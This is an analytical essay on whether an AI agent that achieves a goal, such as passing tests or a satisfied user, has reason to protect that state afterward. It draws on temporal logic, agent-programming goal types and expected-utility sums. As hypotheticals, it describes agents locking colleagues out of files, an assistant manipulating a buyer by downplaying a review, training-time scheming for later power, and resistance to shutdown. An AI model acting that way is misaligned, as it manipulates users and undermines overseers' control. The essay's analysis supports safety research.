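# Whether achieving a world-state goal creates concern for that state persisting

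## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Many of the goals people give agents are conditions of the world, such as a room at twenty degrees, a meeting in everyone's calendar, or a program without errors. Reaching such a condition is a different job from keeping it, and programmers who write an agent's goals by hand have to decide which they mean. Today's agents mostly get their goals from training and from loosely worded requests, which often don't specify when the goal ends.

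Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make the tests pass. Tests are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should. They pass at noon, but an hour later a colleague's change breaks three of them. Does the agent's goal give it a reason to act?

The instruction allows either answer. If the job was to get the tests to pass, the agent finished at noon and isn't responsible for fixing the later breakage. If the job was for the tests to be passing, the agent has work to do at one o'clock, and arguably had some earlier, such as anticipating and blocking the colleague's change or running a process that reverses any edit that makes a test fail. The instruction doesn't request or forbid such measures.

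An assistant might instead have the goal that its user be satisfied. A user asks which laptop to buy and leaves the conversation happy with the recommendation, but that evening she finds a harsh review of the laptop. Her satisfaction is harder to check than a test result, it can fade without anyone doing anything, and any attempt to preserve it means influencing her. The assistant might send her a correction, which she would probably welcome, but it might also play down the bad review or steer her away from reviews altogether. Overprotecting her satisfaction in this way is manipulation, whereas a coding agent that overprotects its tests is only a nuisance to colleagues.

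### Goals that end and goals that do not

Saying that a program "wants" or "cares about" something need not imply that it has feelings. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI models will feign good behaviour during training, treats an AI as goal-directed if it makes sense to see it as using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. In that sense, the coding agent cares about the tests at one o'clock if its plans depend on its predictions about them.

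Both examples involve a *world-state goal*, a goal whose object is a condition of the world and not an action or a reward signal. "The tests pass" is a world-state goal, but "run the tests" is not, because it names an action and ends when the action does. "Get a high score from the grader" is not one either, because its object is the signal that training uses to judge the work. The distinction between states and actions comes from agent programming, the branch of computer science that builds agents with explicitly written goals. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviews the kinds of goal used in that field, and its first distinction is between goals to reach certain states of affairs and goals to execute actions.

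World-state goals are of two kinds, depending on whether the agent drops the goal once it is met. An *achievement goal* is a goal to make a condition true at some time, and the agent drops the goal once it believes the condition is true. A *maintenance goal* is a goal to keep a condition true, and the agent retains the goal while the condition holds. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) illustrates maintenance with a thermostat, whose goal is to keep the temperature within an acceptable range.

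Plenty of ordinary requests combine the two. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, describe a personal assistant that books a meeting. Programmers would normally write this as an achievement goal: get the meeting into every participant's calendar, then stop. But diaries change, and the user wants the meeting to stay in them, with a new time if a key participant drops out. What the user has in mind is an *achieve-then-maintain goal*, a goal to make a condition true and then keep it true, either for ever or until a stated event. Here the event is the meeting itself. (All these types have exact definitions in temporal logic.)

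These terms vary in meaning across fields. In *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of an AI textbook, an achievement goal is a proposition that must be true in the final state of a plan, while a "transient goal" need only be true at some point during the plan. Under this definition, an agent whose tests passed at noon but broke before the plan ended has failed its achievement goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead uses "transient" for goals that guide an agent toward a specific target, as opposed to goals that it continuously monitors and enforces. The agent-programming sense of "achievement goal", in which success ends the goal, suits the coding agent best, because the question is whether success does end it.

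A *protective action* is anything an agent does after success to keep the achieved state from being undone, or to restore it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes a Mars robot whose goal is to keep its fuel above a threshold. A reactive robot refuels when the level drops too low, while a proactive robot avoids situations in which the level would drop. Similarly, a reactive coding agent would make a repair at one o'clock, while a proactive one would block the colleague's change at half past twelve. Prevention is more worrying than restoration because it restricts people who have not yet broken anything and might never have done so.

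Commercial coding agents already offer something very close to a pure achievement goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the documentation for a command in its coding agent Claude Code, uses the same example. The user types a condition, such as all the tests in one folder passing, and the agent works on it turn after turn. After each turn, a separate, smaller model judges whether the condition holds. If it judges that the condition holds, the software clears the goal and does not restore it if the user closes the session and resumes it later. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command of the same name, which can keep improving a set of prompts until they reach a target score.

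Under such a command, the breakage at one o'clock would trigger no response. That is because of the software around the model, and it leaves open whether the model would have acted to protect the result if given the chance at half past twelve. The command also shows how much the definition of an achievement goal depends on belief. Claude Code's checking model runs no tests and has access only to what the agent has put into the conversation, so a false report of success could end the goal just as a true one could.

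### Three motives for the same behaviour

Suppose the coding agent keeps working after every test has passed. It reruns the tests twice, then adds a rule that stops colleagues from changing the files. The agent might be doing this because it cares about the tests continuing to pass. But it would behave in much the same way if it doubted that it had ever succeeded, or if it had some further aim that the passing tests serve.

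Doubt is the least obvious of these. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagines the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* as a program whose task is to fill one cauldron. Extra buckets earn no extra points, but the broom maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it fetches another bucket because doing so may raise that probability slightly. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the same behaviour in an agent built only to produce ten paperclips. Even when the tenth seems to be finished, a little more certainty about the count is always worth more to the agent than stopping. Both agents would keep working even if they had no interest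 in whether the water or the paperclips would still be there the next day.

Soares's own examples show how easily doubt about whether a state was reached can be confused with concern for whether it lasts. The broom might keep pouring in case "fullness" requires water slightly above the brim, which is a doubt of the first kind. It might also keep pouring in case the cauldron has a leak. A leak could mean that the cauldron was never quite full, or that it is full now but will not be in an hour. The second possibility matters only to an agent that cares whether the cauldron stays full.

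The coding agent may also guard the tests because its goal is the program's release, and the company will ship on Friday only if they pass. Philosophers call this *instrumental concern*, which means caring about a state as a means to something else. *Final concern* means caring about a state for its own sake. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expects any sufficiently capable system to prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Passing tests can be a means to an agent's goal in the same way as electricity or computing power.

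A single episode of guarding will rarely tell these motives apart. Even a repair at one o'clock is ambiguous. An agent with nothing but an achievement goal, and a sliver of doubt about noon, has some reason to make the tests pass again, because a second success is insurance against having misread the first. It takes a change in the circumstances to separate them:

- Give the agent conclusive proof that the tests passed at noon. Guarding that came from doubt should stop.
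- Ship the release early, or cancel it. Guarding that served the release should stop.
- If the guarding survives both, lasting concern for the tests becomes the likelier explanation, although some other aim that nobody has thought of could still be behind it.

The same goes for the assistant. If it writes to the laptop buyer the next day to ask whether she is still happy, it may care about her continued satisfaction, or it may be unsure that she was ever satisfied. It may also want a good rating, which gives it reason to keep her content only until she fills in the feedback form.

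The difference affects how to fix the behaviour. Setting an end date on the agent's interest in the tests won't stop it from repeatedly rechecking them until then, and a better test report won't help if the agent already knows it succeeded and wants the success to last.

### Why it matters whether the concern lasts

An agent can do obvious harm without a hidden agenda, for example by locking its colleagues out of their own files and so turning a morning's work into an open-ended task. The larger worry in AI safety is about training, and explaining it requires another pair of terms.

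An *episode* is the stretch of time over which training rewards or penalises the model for the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith warns against confusing this with what engineers would naturally call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, because training may push a model to look further ahead than that. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can exceed six months, because nothing that happens afterwards can affect the updates to the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* instead defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. If a model does a piece of work and then, for a separate reward, checks it for mistakes, the two belong to different episodes.

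A *beyond-episode goal* is one that gives weight to what happens after the episode ends. Suppose training scores the coding agent on the test run at noon and on nothing later. One o'clock is then outside the episode, and an agent that cares whether the tests pass at one has a beyond-episode goal. If training instead scored the agent on a test run at five, the same concern would fall within the episode. The wording of a goal alone therefore doesn't show whether it reaches past the episode.

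A beyond-episode goal is also different from a maintenance goal. A maintenance goal can fit within a single episode, as when an agent aims to keep a server running for a ten-minute exercise. An achievement goal can extend beyond its episode if the agent has not reached it. Carlsmith, arguing that goals do not come with time limits by default, raises the possibility that a model that runs out of time on a maths problem may still care whether the problem gets solved. Some goals give no weight to later consequences. For example, a model might care that its answer is honest and be indifferent to everything that follows from the answer.

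An agent that cares about what happens after the episode also has reason to care whether further training changes its goal, whether its developers release it, and how much it can do after release. Performing well in training may be the best way to get the outcome it wants on all three. Carlsmith calls a model's behavior *scheming* when it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware of its own situation, and trained by the standard methods of 2023, and described the figure as a number from the gut. A model that cares only about results within its episode lacks this motive, though it may still deceive its trainers to get a reward within the episode.

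Lasting concern is not enough to make a model scheme. Carlsmith lists three prerequisites for scheming. The model must have a beyond-episode goal. It must have situational awareness, which means that it understands that it is a model in training and what the training will reward. And it must believe that pursuing reward now will serve its later goal by getting more power for itself or other AIs. A coding agent could want its tests to pass next week without knowing that it is in training. It could also know this and still see no use for power, since the easy way to keep a few tests passing is to fix them when they break. Carlsmith expects scheming to follow much more reliably from very resource-hungry goals, such as maximising some quantity over all of space and time. He finds other motives less worrying, such as those of a model that wants its developers to get raises and aims for high reward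 because it calculates that the raises will follow. That model has a lasting aim and is strategic about its training, but it is not seeking power for AIs.

People also ask for lasting concern, and often should. A thermostat, for example, is useful because it keeps a room warm after first heating it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to running Claude Code over long stretches, describes one command that stops at success and another for ongoing work. In its example of ongoing work, the agent checks a proposed code change every five minutes, answers reviewers' comments and repairs any automated tests that fail. If a colleague later breaks those tests, the user wants the agent to fix them. The agent continues until the user cancels the command or the project accepts the change. The instruction "make the tests pass" doesn't specify an end point like this.

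## How logic separates reaching a state from keeping it

"Make the tests pass" can mean several things, such as that the tests must pass once or that they must keep passing. Linear temporal logic expresses each requirement with a different formula. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 to specify how concurrent programs should behave, and agent programming researchers later used it to express goals.

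The logic describes a *trace*, which is a sequence of moments with a record of the conditions that hold at each one. Besides the ordinary "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), the goals in question need three operators. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, gloss them roughly as follows:

- "Eventually p" (◇p) is true if p holds now or at some later moment.
- "Always p" (□p) is true if p holds now and at every later moment.
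- "p until e" (p U e) is true if e holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

In logic, "p until e" is stricter than the English word "until" in one way and looser in another. It is stricter because e must happen. If the goal is for the tests to pass until the release, and the company cancels the release, the formula is false even if the tests always pass. It is looser because p doesn't have to hold at the moment e occurs, so the formula can be true even if the release ships with broken tests, provided they broke at exactly that moment.

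The requirement that e happen can give an agent a reason to bring e about. Dastani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must not book travel until someone approves the budget. If approval is outside the assistant's control, it can only wait. But if it has plans for getting the budget approved, this formula gives it a reason to use them, since the goal fails without an approval. The "weak until" expresses only the restriction. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali define it in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* as "p until e, or else p for ever".

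### The goal types and the calendar

With these operators, the goals from the previous section can have exact definitions. Dastani and colleagues' list includes:

- Eventually p: ◇p. This is the achievement goal.
- Always p: □p. This is a maintenance goal with no end.
- p until e: p U e. This is a maintenance goal that ends at an event.
- Eventually p, and then always p: ◇□p. This is an achieve-then-maintain goal with no end. (Their version, ◇(t ∧ □p), has a separate trigger t that marks where the keeping starts. Using p as its own trigger gives the shorter formula.)
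- Eventually p, and then q until e: ◇(p ∧ (q U e)). This is an achieve-then-maintain goal that ends at an event.

The last pattern comes from their calendar example. The assistant's goal is ◇(scheduled ∧ (available U occurs)), which means that at some moment the meeting is in the calendar, and from then on the participants are available until it occurs. The condition to achieve is scheduling, but the condition to maintain is availability, because a calendar entry is of little use if the participants can no longer attend.

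Suppose the assistant books the meeting on Monday for Thursday, and on Tuesday a key participant drops out. Monday's booking no longer satisfies the part of the formula in brackets, because availability lapsed before the meeting occurred. The goal can still be met, because "eventually" allows a later booking to count. On Wednesday the assistant finds a new time on Friday, everyone remains available, and the meeting takes place, so Wednesday's booking makes the formula true. Had the assistant stopped on Monday, it would have met the goal "eventually scheduled", but the meeting would not have taken place. After the meeting, the participants' availability no longer affects the goal.

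There is also a recurring type of goal, □(t → (p U e)), which means that every time t happens, p must hold until e. In the travel example, whenever the budget runs out, the assistant may not book until someone approves a new budget. Approval lifts the ban on booking, but the goal remains in force because the new budget can run out too.

### When an agent may drop a goal

A formula specifies which traces satisfy the goal, but a running agent also needs a rule for when to stop. van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore attach conditions to each goal that determine when the agent activates, suspends or drops it. An achievement goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal once it believes either holds.

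This rule has two versions. In one, the agent checks the conditions while carrying out a plan and abandons the rest as soon as it believes it has succeeded. In the other, it finishes the plan before checking. Suppose a coding agent plans to fix a bug, run the tests and then lock the files. Under the second version, it will lock the files even after the tests have passed. The lock protects the result, although the agent has a pure achievement goal and no doubts about its success. Leftover steps in a plan are therefore another possible explanation for protective behaviour, alongside the three motives from the previous section.

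The classic account of commitment, Cohen and Levesque's *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), defines an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. In the definition as set out by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent has a "persistent goal" that p if it believes p is false now, has chosen that p be true later, and will not give up that choice before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent with this sort of commitment as "fanatically committed". Both terms are confusing here because they refer only to persistence in pursuing p, and even a fanatically committed agent stops when it believes p is true.

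Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to adopt an intention relative to other beliefs and goals. In their logic, this corresponds to instrumental concern, such as wanting tests to pass only for the sake of the release.

A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that p is false, so an agent can't have one for a state it believes already holds. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that this makes it impossible to intend the same action twice in a row, since an agent that has just done something can't be committed to having done it. Creel and colleagues reply that the second action has a different intended outcome. A lumberjack's next chop is meant to make a deeper cut, and a second ring of an alarm is for whoever is within earshot now. Similarly, after the tests break at one o'clock, the agent may adopt the goal that they pass again, but this can be treated as a new goal, which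 the goal completed at noon gives it no reason to adopt.

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduces GOAL, a programming language with an axiom that an agent which believes p does not have the goal to achieve p. Under another axiom, an agent that has a goal also has as a goal anything which that goal logically entails and which the agent does not yet believe to be true. If an agent's only goal is "the tests pass and the manual is finished", the subgoal about the tests disappears when the tests pass. If they break before the manual is finished, the subgoal returns, because the larger goal is still unmet and still entails it. From outside, this looks like a lasting concern for the tests, but it stops as soon as the tests pass and the manual is finished at the same time.

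Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010) note in *On the life-cycle of BDI agent goals* that an agent may never drop a maintenance goal, which is a goal to keep some condition p true. An achievement goal has the form "eventually p", and one check that finds p true establishes this for good, so the agent can then rightly drop the goal. A maintenance goal has the form "always p", which a single failed check refutes but no number of passed checks can establish while there is more time to come.

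Dastani and colleagues' rules work similarly. An agent with the goal of maintaining p until e drops that goal once it believes e. To represent a goal of maintaining p forever, they replace e with a contradiction, which the agent will never believe. The agent suspends a recurring goal between stretches of work but never drops it, so limiting each stretch does not limit how long the agent keeps the goal.

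### Repairing a break and preventing one

Reactive and proactive maintenance have different formulas. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the reactive goal as □(¬p → ◇p), which means that whenever p is false, p is true at some later moment. Under their rule, the goal is dormant while the agent believes p is true and becomes active again when the agent believes p is false.

This requirement is equivalent to "always eventually p", so a test suite that keeps failing every morning and passing every afternoon forever satisfies it. The formula also sets no limit on how long a repair may take, so an engineer who wants the tests passing again within ten minutes has to add that limit.

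"Always p" is much stricter, since a single failure makes it permanently false. It therefore gives an agent reason to prevent failures, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe as the ideal case. They add that this may require the agent to refrain from some actions as well as take others. But if the agent also drops goals that have become impossible, it has no reason to restore p after a failure. On the formulas alone, the strict goal gives the agent a reason to block the colleague's change at half past twelve, while the weak one gives it a reason to repair the tests at one o'clock. An agent that does both has a goal that combines them, such as ◇□p, or a preference for fewer and shorter failures. How hard it tries at either depends on drawbacks and probabilities, which these formulas leave out.

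Dastani and colleagues build their framework on the proactive kind. They assume the agent looks ahead well enough that a maintained condition never breaks. If it breaks anyway, their general rules suspend the goal until the condition is true again, but include no step for making it true. In the calendar example, the formula allows a new booking after Tuesday's cancellation, but an agent with only these rules would not look for one unless a programmer added that step.

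It is easy to write a goal that lasts longer than intended. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues want a reactive goal that ends at an event e, and their rule drops the goal when the agent believes e. But their formula for the goal is (□(¬p → ◇p)) U e. Unless e is true immediately, the part in brackets must hold at the start, and its "always" (□) then covers every later moment, including those after e. Taken literally, the formula requires p to be restored whenever it is false, even after e. Removing the "always" would bring the formula much closer to the rule.

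### Four readings of one record

Suppose the tests fail at eleven, pass at noon, fail at one and pass again at two. They are still passing at three, when the company ships the release. There are at least four things that "the tests pass" could have meant:

- *Reached once*: the tests pass at some moment.
- *Never lost*: the tests fail up to some moment and pass at every moment from then on, so that the first success is also the last.
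- *Settled*: there is some moment from which the tests always pass, whatever happened before it.
- *Kept until release*: at some moment the tests pass, and they go on passing until the release.

Plain "always p" is not among them because the tests failed at eleven, which makes it false from the start. In such a case, Dastani and colleagues' agent first achieves p and then adopts the goal of maintaining it indefinitely, which is in effect "never lost".

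Whether each formula is true depends on where the record stops. In the table, r stands for the release.

| Reading | Formula | Stops at noon | Stops at one | Stops at three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached once | ◇p | true | true | true |
| Never lost | (¬p) U □p | true | false | false |
| Settled | ◇□p | true | false | true |
| Kept until release | ◇(p ∧ (p U r)) | false | false | true |

The full record satisfies every reading except "never lost". At noon, only "kept until release" is not yet satisfied, because the release has not happened. A developer who saw the record only up to that point could not tell which of the other three readings the agent was trying to satisfy.

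"Kept until release" succeeds at three because of the tests' second run of success, which began at two. Many people who ask for the tests to pass until the release would object to the failure at one. Those people want the first success to last until the release, which requires a stricter formula, just as "never lost" is stricter than "settled".

The laptop buyer's case has the same structure if she feels reassured the day after reading the harsh review and is still satisfied when the return period ends. "The user is satisfied" could mean that she is satisfied at some point, that if she is ever satisfied she stays satisfied, that she eventually becomes satisfied for good, or that she stays satisfied until the return period ends. The table applies to her case if the end of the return period replaces the release.

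The conditions also differ in what the assistant could do to meet them. Under "never lost", an honest correction the next day comes too late, because she has already been dissatisfied. Only something that kept her from reading the review, or from being troubled by it, would have preserved the first success. Under "settled", the correction can work, but so can playing down the review. The trace is the same either way, because it records that she is satisfied but not how she became so. This is a limit of the chosen conditions more than of the logic. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues let a trace include an agent's actions, so a designer could add a second requirement, such as "always, the assistant does not mislead her", but would have to think of it first.

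### Records that stop

Linear temporal logic originally described traces that never end, but logs, test runs and training episodes are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. For example, "eventually always p" becomes equivalent to "p holds at the last step".

If p holds from some moment to the end of the record, then it holds at the last step. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, then it holds from that step to the end. Earlier steps make no difference, so the three o'clock column would have the same entry under "settled" if the tests had failed all day and started passing at one minute to three.

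On a finite trace, "always eventually p", the reactive goal, is equivalent to "eventually always p", because both hold exactly when p is true at the last step. No later moment remains at that step, so "eventually p" can hold there only if p is true then. If p is true then, every earlier moment has a later one at which p is true. The two formulas differ on an infinite trace, where tests that alternate forever between passing and failing satisfy "always eventually p" but not "eventually always p". If the trace ends with the tests passing, both formulas are satisfied whether the agent fixed the tests for good or had to keep repairing them.

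De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "eventually" and "always" directly inside one another is never meaningful on finite traces. Formulas that connect them through another condition are still meaningful, such as "whenever q holds, p holds later". So a developer who wants a state to hold at more than the last step has to specify the period that matters, such as from noon until the release, and check every moment in it.

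What a finite record implies about the future depends on how one continues it. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali consider a continuation in which an "end" event repeats forever and every other condition is false. "Eventually p" has the same truth value on the record and on this continuation, but "always p" can be true of the whole record and is false of any continuation in which p lapses. They also mention a continuation from earlier work that repeats the last state forever, which suits conditions that describe the world. On that assumption, tests that pass at three pass forever, and "settled" is true of the infinite trace as well. Neither continuation is a forecast. Whether the tests keep passing depends on the colleagues, and a log that stops at three contains no information about what they will do at four.

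Every trace on which p settles is also a trace on which p is reached. The converse is false, because in the record that stops at one o'clock the tests have passed but are no longer passing. Persistence is therefore a separate part of a goal's content, and a designer who wants it must add it. An agent can have the goal that the tests pass, and fully achieve it, without any concern for whether they pass an hour later.

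In agent programming, the designer writes the goal formula and the rule for dropping it into the agent, so anyone can check which reading the agent has. A language model that learned its aims in training has no such explicit specification. Logic can show what each reading would require of the model and which records would distinguish the readings, but it can't establish whether the model has any of these goals, or which ones.

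## What a planning agent has reason to do after it succeeds

Decision theory lets an agent decide how much effort a goal deserves, whereas a temporal formula is only true or false of a record. The theory represents what an agent wants by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each way that events could turn out, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. This framework has no rule for dropping a goal. The agent has the same utility function after success as before, so it has a reason to act as long as some action would raise expected utility.

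### What guarding is worth

Suppose the coding agent has just made its tests pass and is certain they pass. At each step from now on (say, an hour), there is a 5% chance that a colleague's change breaks the tests, unless the agent guards them, which prevents any breakage. Assume for now that guarding doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, and that tests that break stay broken. The value of guarding is the agent's expected utility with it minus its expected utility without it.

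If an agent's utility is 1 when the tests pass at any moment and 0 when they never do, then once they have passed, its utility stays at 1 whatever happens later. Guarding the passing state therefore adds 1 − 1 = 0. This is the closest a utility function comes to an achievement goal.

If utility is 1 when the tests pass ten steps from now, and nothing else counts, then the tests have to survive ten steps. Guarded tests certainly will. Unguarded tests survive each step with probability 0.95, so guarding is worth

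1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

With one step to go the value is down to 0.05, and after the tenth step it is zero.

An agent might instead get 1 for every step at which the tests pass, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. Economists call 0.99 the discount factor. The two streams are then worth

guarded: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

unguarded: 1 + (0.99 × 0.95) + (0.99 × 0.95)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 16.8

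and guarding is worth about 83. Discounting doesn't bring this to an end. If the tests are still passing at step 500, the future looks exactly as it did at the start, and guarding from then on is again worth 83 in the units of that moment. A much more impatient agent does care less. With a discount factor of 0.5 the streams are worth 2 and about 1.9, so guarding adds only 5% of the guarded total, where before it added 83%. This fits a remark in *Superintelligence 12* that short time horizons make long-term investments less attractive to an agent.

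All three agents could behave identically until the tests first pass. They want the same state of the world and differ only in when they want it to hold.

These sums depend heavily on the assumption that broken tests stay broken. Suppose the agent can repair them in one step without penalty. The value of the unguarded stream rises from 16.8 to about 95, because each break now loses only one step, and guarding adds less than 5. For the agent that cares only about step ten, a break at step four no longer matters, and guarding adds just under 0.05. So an agent can care about the tests for ever and still have little reason to stop colleagues from editing them. Prevention becomes valuable when losses are hard to reverse. A customer who has stopped trusting a shopping assistant may be harder to win back than a test is to fix, so an assistant that valued her continued satisfaction would have more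 reason to act early.

### What guarding costs

Guarding normally takes time or computing power, so we subtract *c* from the agent's utility for each step it spends guarding. We again assume that breaks are permanent.

An agent that only needed the tests to pass once has reason not to lock the files afterward if doing so carries any penalty for effort. With no penalty, it is indifferent between locking the files and doing nothing, so it might do either. A small penalty for effort therefore serves the same purpose as the drop rule in agent programming.

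The agent whose goal is dated step ten should guard during a step if 0.05 times the value of still having passing tests at the end of that step exceeds *c*. During the last step that value is 1, so the agent guards if *c* is below 0.05. Passing tests are worth less earlier on, because the agent will have to do more guarding before step ten. Guarding for all ten steps adds 0.40 in expected value, before subtracting *c* for each step. If *c* is 0.02, the total subtracted is 0.20, and the agent guards throughout. If *c* is 0.045, the total is 0.45, so guarding throughout is worse than never guarding. The best plan is then to leave the tests alone for seven steps and, if they are still passing, guard them for the last three.

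For the agent that counts every step at a discount of 0.99, permanent guarding is worth 100 × (1 − *c*). This exceeds 16.8 whenever *c* is below about 0.83, so the agent would guard even if doing so used up most of each step's value. If it can repair breaks without giving up any value, the threshold for *c* falls to 0.047.

A lock on the files is different because it reduces the agent's utility only once, when the agent sets it up. Suppose the reduction is 5. The lock would then be well worth setting up for the agent that counts every step, but not nearly worth it for the agent with a date. The lock also inconveniences the colleagues, but that affects the agent's decision only if its utility function includes their inconvenience.

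When listing things that would be useful to an agent, it is easy to overlook what it takes to get them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, he writes, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. His other example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery.

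### Doubt about having succeeded

The milk example is convincing until the milk is delivered. After that, nobody is waiting, and the AI might start making sure that it really delivered the milk.

Nick Bostrom described this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, an AI that runs a factory causes disaster by trying to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that even if its goal were to make one million paperclips instead, there would be "no reason for the AI to cease activity upon achieving its goal", unless it had a special kind of motivation or its goal penalised plans with very wide effects. Like the broom that keeps filling a full cauldron, the AI can't be sure it has succeeded, because its count, or its memory of the count, may be wrong.

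To see how much doubt is worth, take an AI whose utility is 1 if a million paperclips ever exist at the same time. What happens to them afterwards counts for nothing. The AI is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. A recount would catch half of the ways in which it might have fallen short, and it would then make the missing paperclips. That raises its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9995, a gain of 0.0005. Another check that halves the remaining doubt adds 0.00025. After *n* such checks the probability of success is

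1 − 0.001 / 2ⁿ

which goes up with every check and never reaches 1. If checking is free, the AI always does better by carrying on.

A recount benefits the AI only by letting it make any missing paperclips. The recount is very likely to make the AI a little more confident and has a small chance of making it much less so. If the AI's beliefs are consistent, these possibilities balance exactly, so its expected confidence after the recount equals its confidence now. An AI that could do nothing about a shortfall would therefore have no reason to look for one. Soares's broom can skip the inspection because it can pour the extra bucket whatever the water level is.

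None of this involves concern for whether the paperclips last. If the AI were certain that there had been a million of them on Monday, it would give up nothing to save them from a furnace on Tuesday. With a little doubt, it would give up a little, because topping up an existing heap is easier than starting again. But at the outset the doubt puts only 0.001 of utility at stake, or 0.1% of the value of success, so all the checking, guarding and topping up it could motivate is worth at most that much. The agent with a date at step ten had 40% of its utility at stake in guarding, and the agent that counted every step had 83%. An agent that makes large sacrifices to protect a result it is nearly sure of probably isn't doing so out of doubt. If the effort requires no sacrifice, this comparison can't show whether doubt is the motive, because even a tiny gain is enough to keep the agent working.

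Danger would not necessarily hold back an AI with this utility function either. If the million paperclips did exist, no later disaster can change that, so the AI can risk everything it has to remove its last doubt about the count. But an AI that has to make a million paperclips every year could lose next year's paperclips by fighting its owners over this year's count, and the chance of that is surely greater than the chance of a mistake that a thousand recounts missed. In this respect, a recurring goal can be safer than a one-time goal.

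### What stops the checking

If each check uses up 0.0001 units of utility, the paperclip AI makes three, which gain it 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125. A fourth would gain 0.0000625, less than it uses up, so the AI stops. If a check uses up more than 0.0005, the AI never starts. It would keep checking forever only if checks used up no utility, or if the amount they used up fell as fast as the doubt.

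Gallow argues that people who expect costs to hardly matter to a very capable AI are assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. This seems right as a point about what we can know in advance, but it doesn't establish that the costs will be high.

Competing aims have the same effect as costs. If an hour on another job adds 0.01 to the AI's expected utility and an hour of recounting paperclips adds 0.0005, the AI will do the other job. But once that job is also done, the AI has no better use for its time than checking whether both jobs succeeded.

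In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that it probably can't. People do have some wants that run out. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air to breathe doesn't usually stockpile oxygen canisters. People also want to make the world better, and that want doesn't run out, so their wants as a whole don't either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many preferences, of which only one needs to be impossible to satisfy. It might be a goal the AI is never certain it has achieved, or something it wants to defend until the end of time. They list these as separate possibilities, although a single goal can give rise to both. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one particular car red, they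 write, could probably find ways to spend more energy on making sure the car was red, and on defences to stop anyone painting it blue. If its utility function counted only whether the car was ever red, the AI would have reason to do the extra checking, but almost no reason to build the defences.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines arguments that AIs will resist being switched off, objects that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. Whether it helps overall depends on what the other goals are and how much weight each has. For example, a coding agent that wants its tests to keep passing and its colleagues to be able to work may lose more than it gains by locking the files.

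These positions are compatible. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works for resources that the agent's other aims have no use for, because a single unsatisfied preference is enough to decide what happens to those resources. The argument is weaker when the agent's other aims count against the protective action, because a small remaining doubt would then have to outweigh those aims. So a lot depends on whether the AI gives any weight to the interests of the people in its way, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to.

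They also doubt that developers can simply build in a cost of effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another supplement to the book, they write that planning towards an outcome is a simpler and more stable structure than planning towards it with limited effort. The limited kind needs extra conditions, one of which is that the agent doesn't build something else to push harder on its behalf. A broom that pays for every bucket it carries may find it worthwhile to make a second broom that carries buckets for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their analogies as simplifications of a deeper reason that is hard to convey. That makes this a judgement about which designs tend to hold together, and the sums above neither support it nor count against it. (Satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough, and deadlines are the other obvious remedies.)

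### Guarding for the sake of something else

Now suppose the coding agent wants the tests to pass only because a release ten steps away depends on them. If the release is worth 1 to the agent, guarding the tests is worth 0.40, the same as for the agent that cared about step ten. If there is only an 80% chance that the company will want to release anything, guarding the tests is worth 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32.

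Cancelling the release would remove this reason to guard the tests, but postponing it can strengthen the reason. If the company moves the release to step twenty, the tests must survive longer, and guarding them is worth 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. An agent with a final concern for the tests at step ten would ignore the new date.

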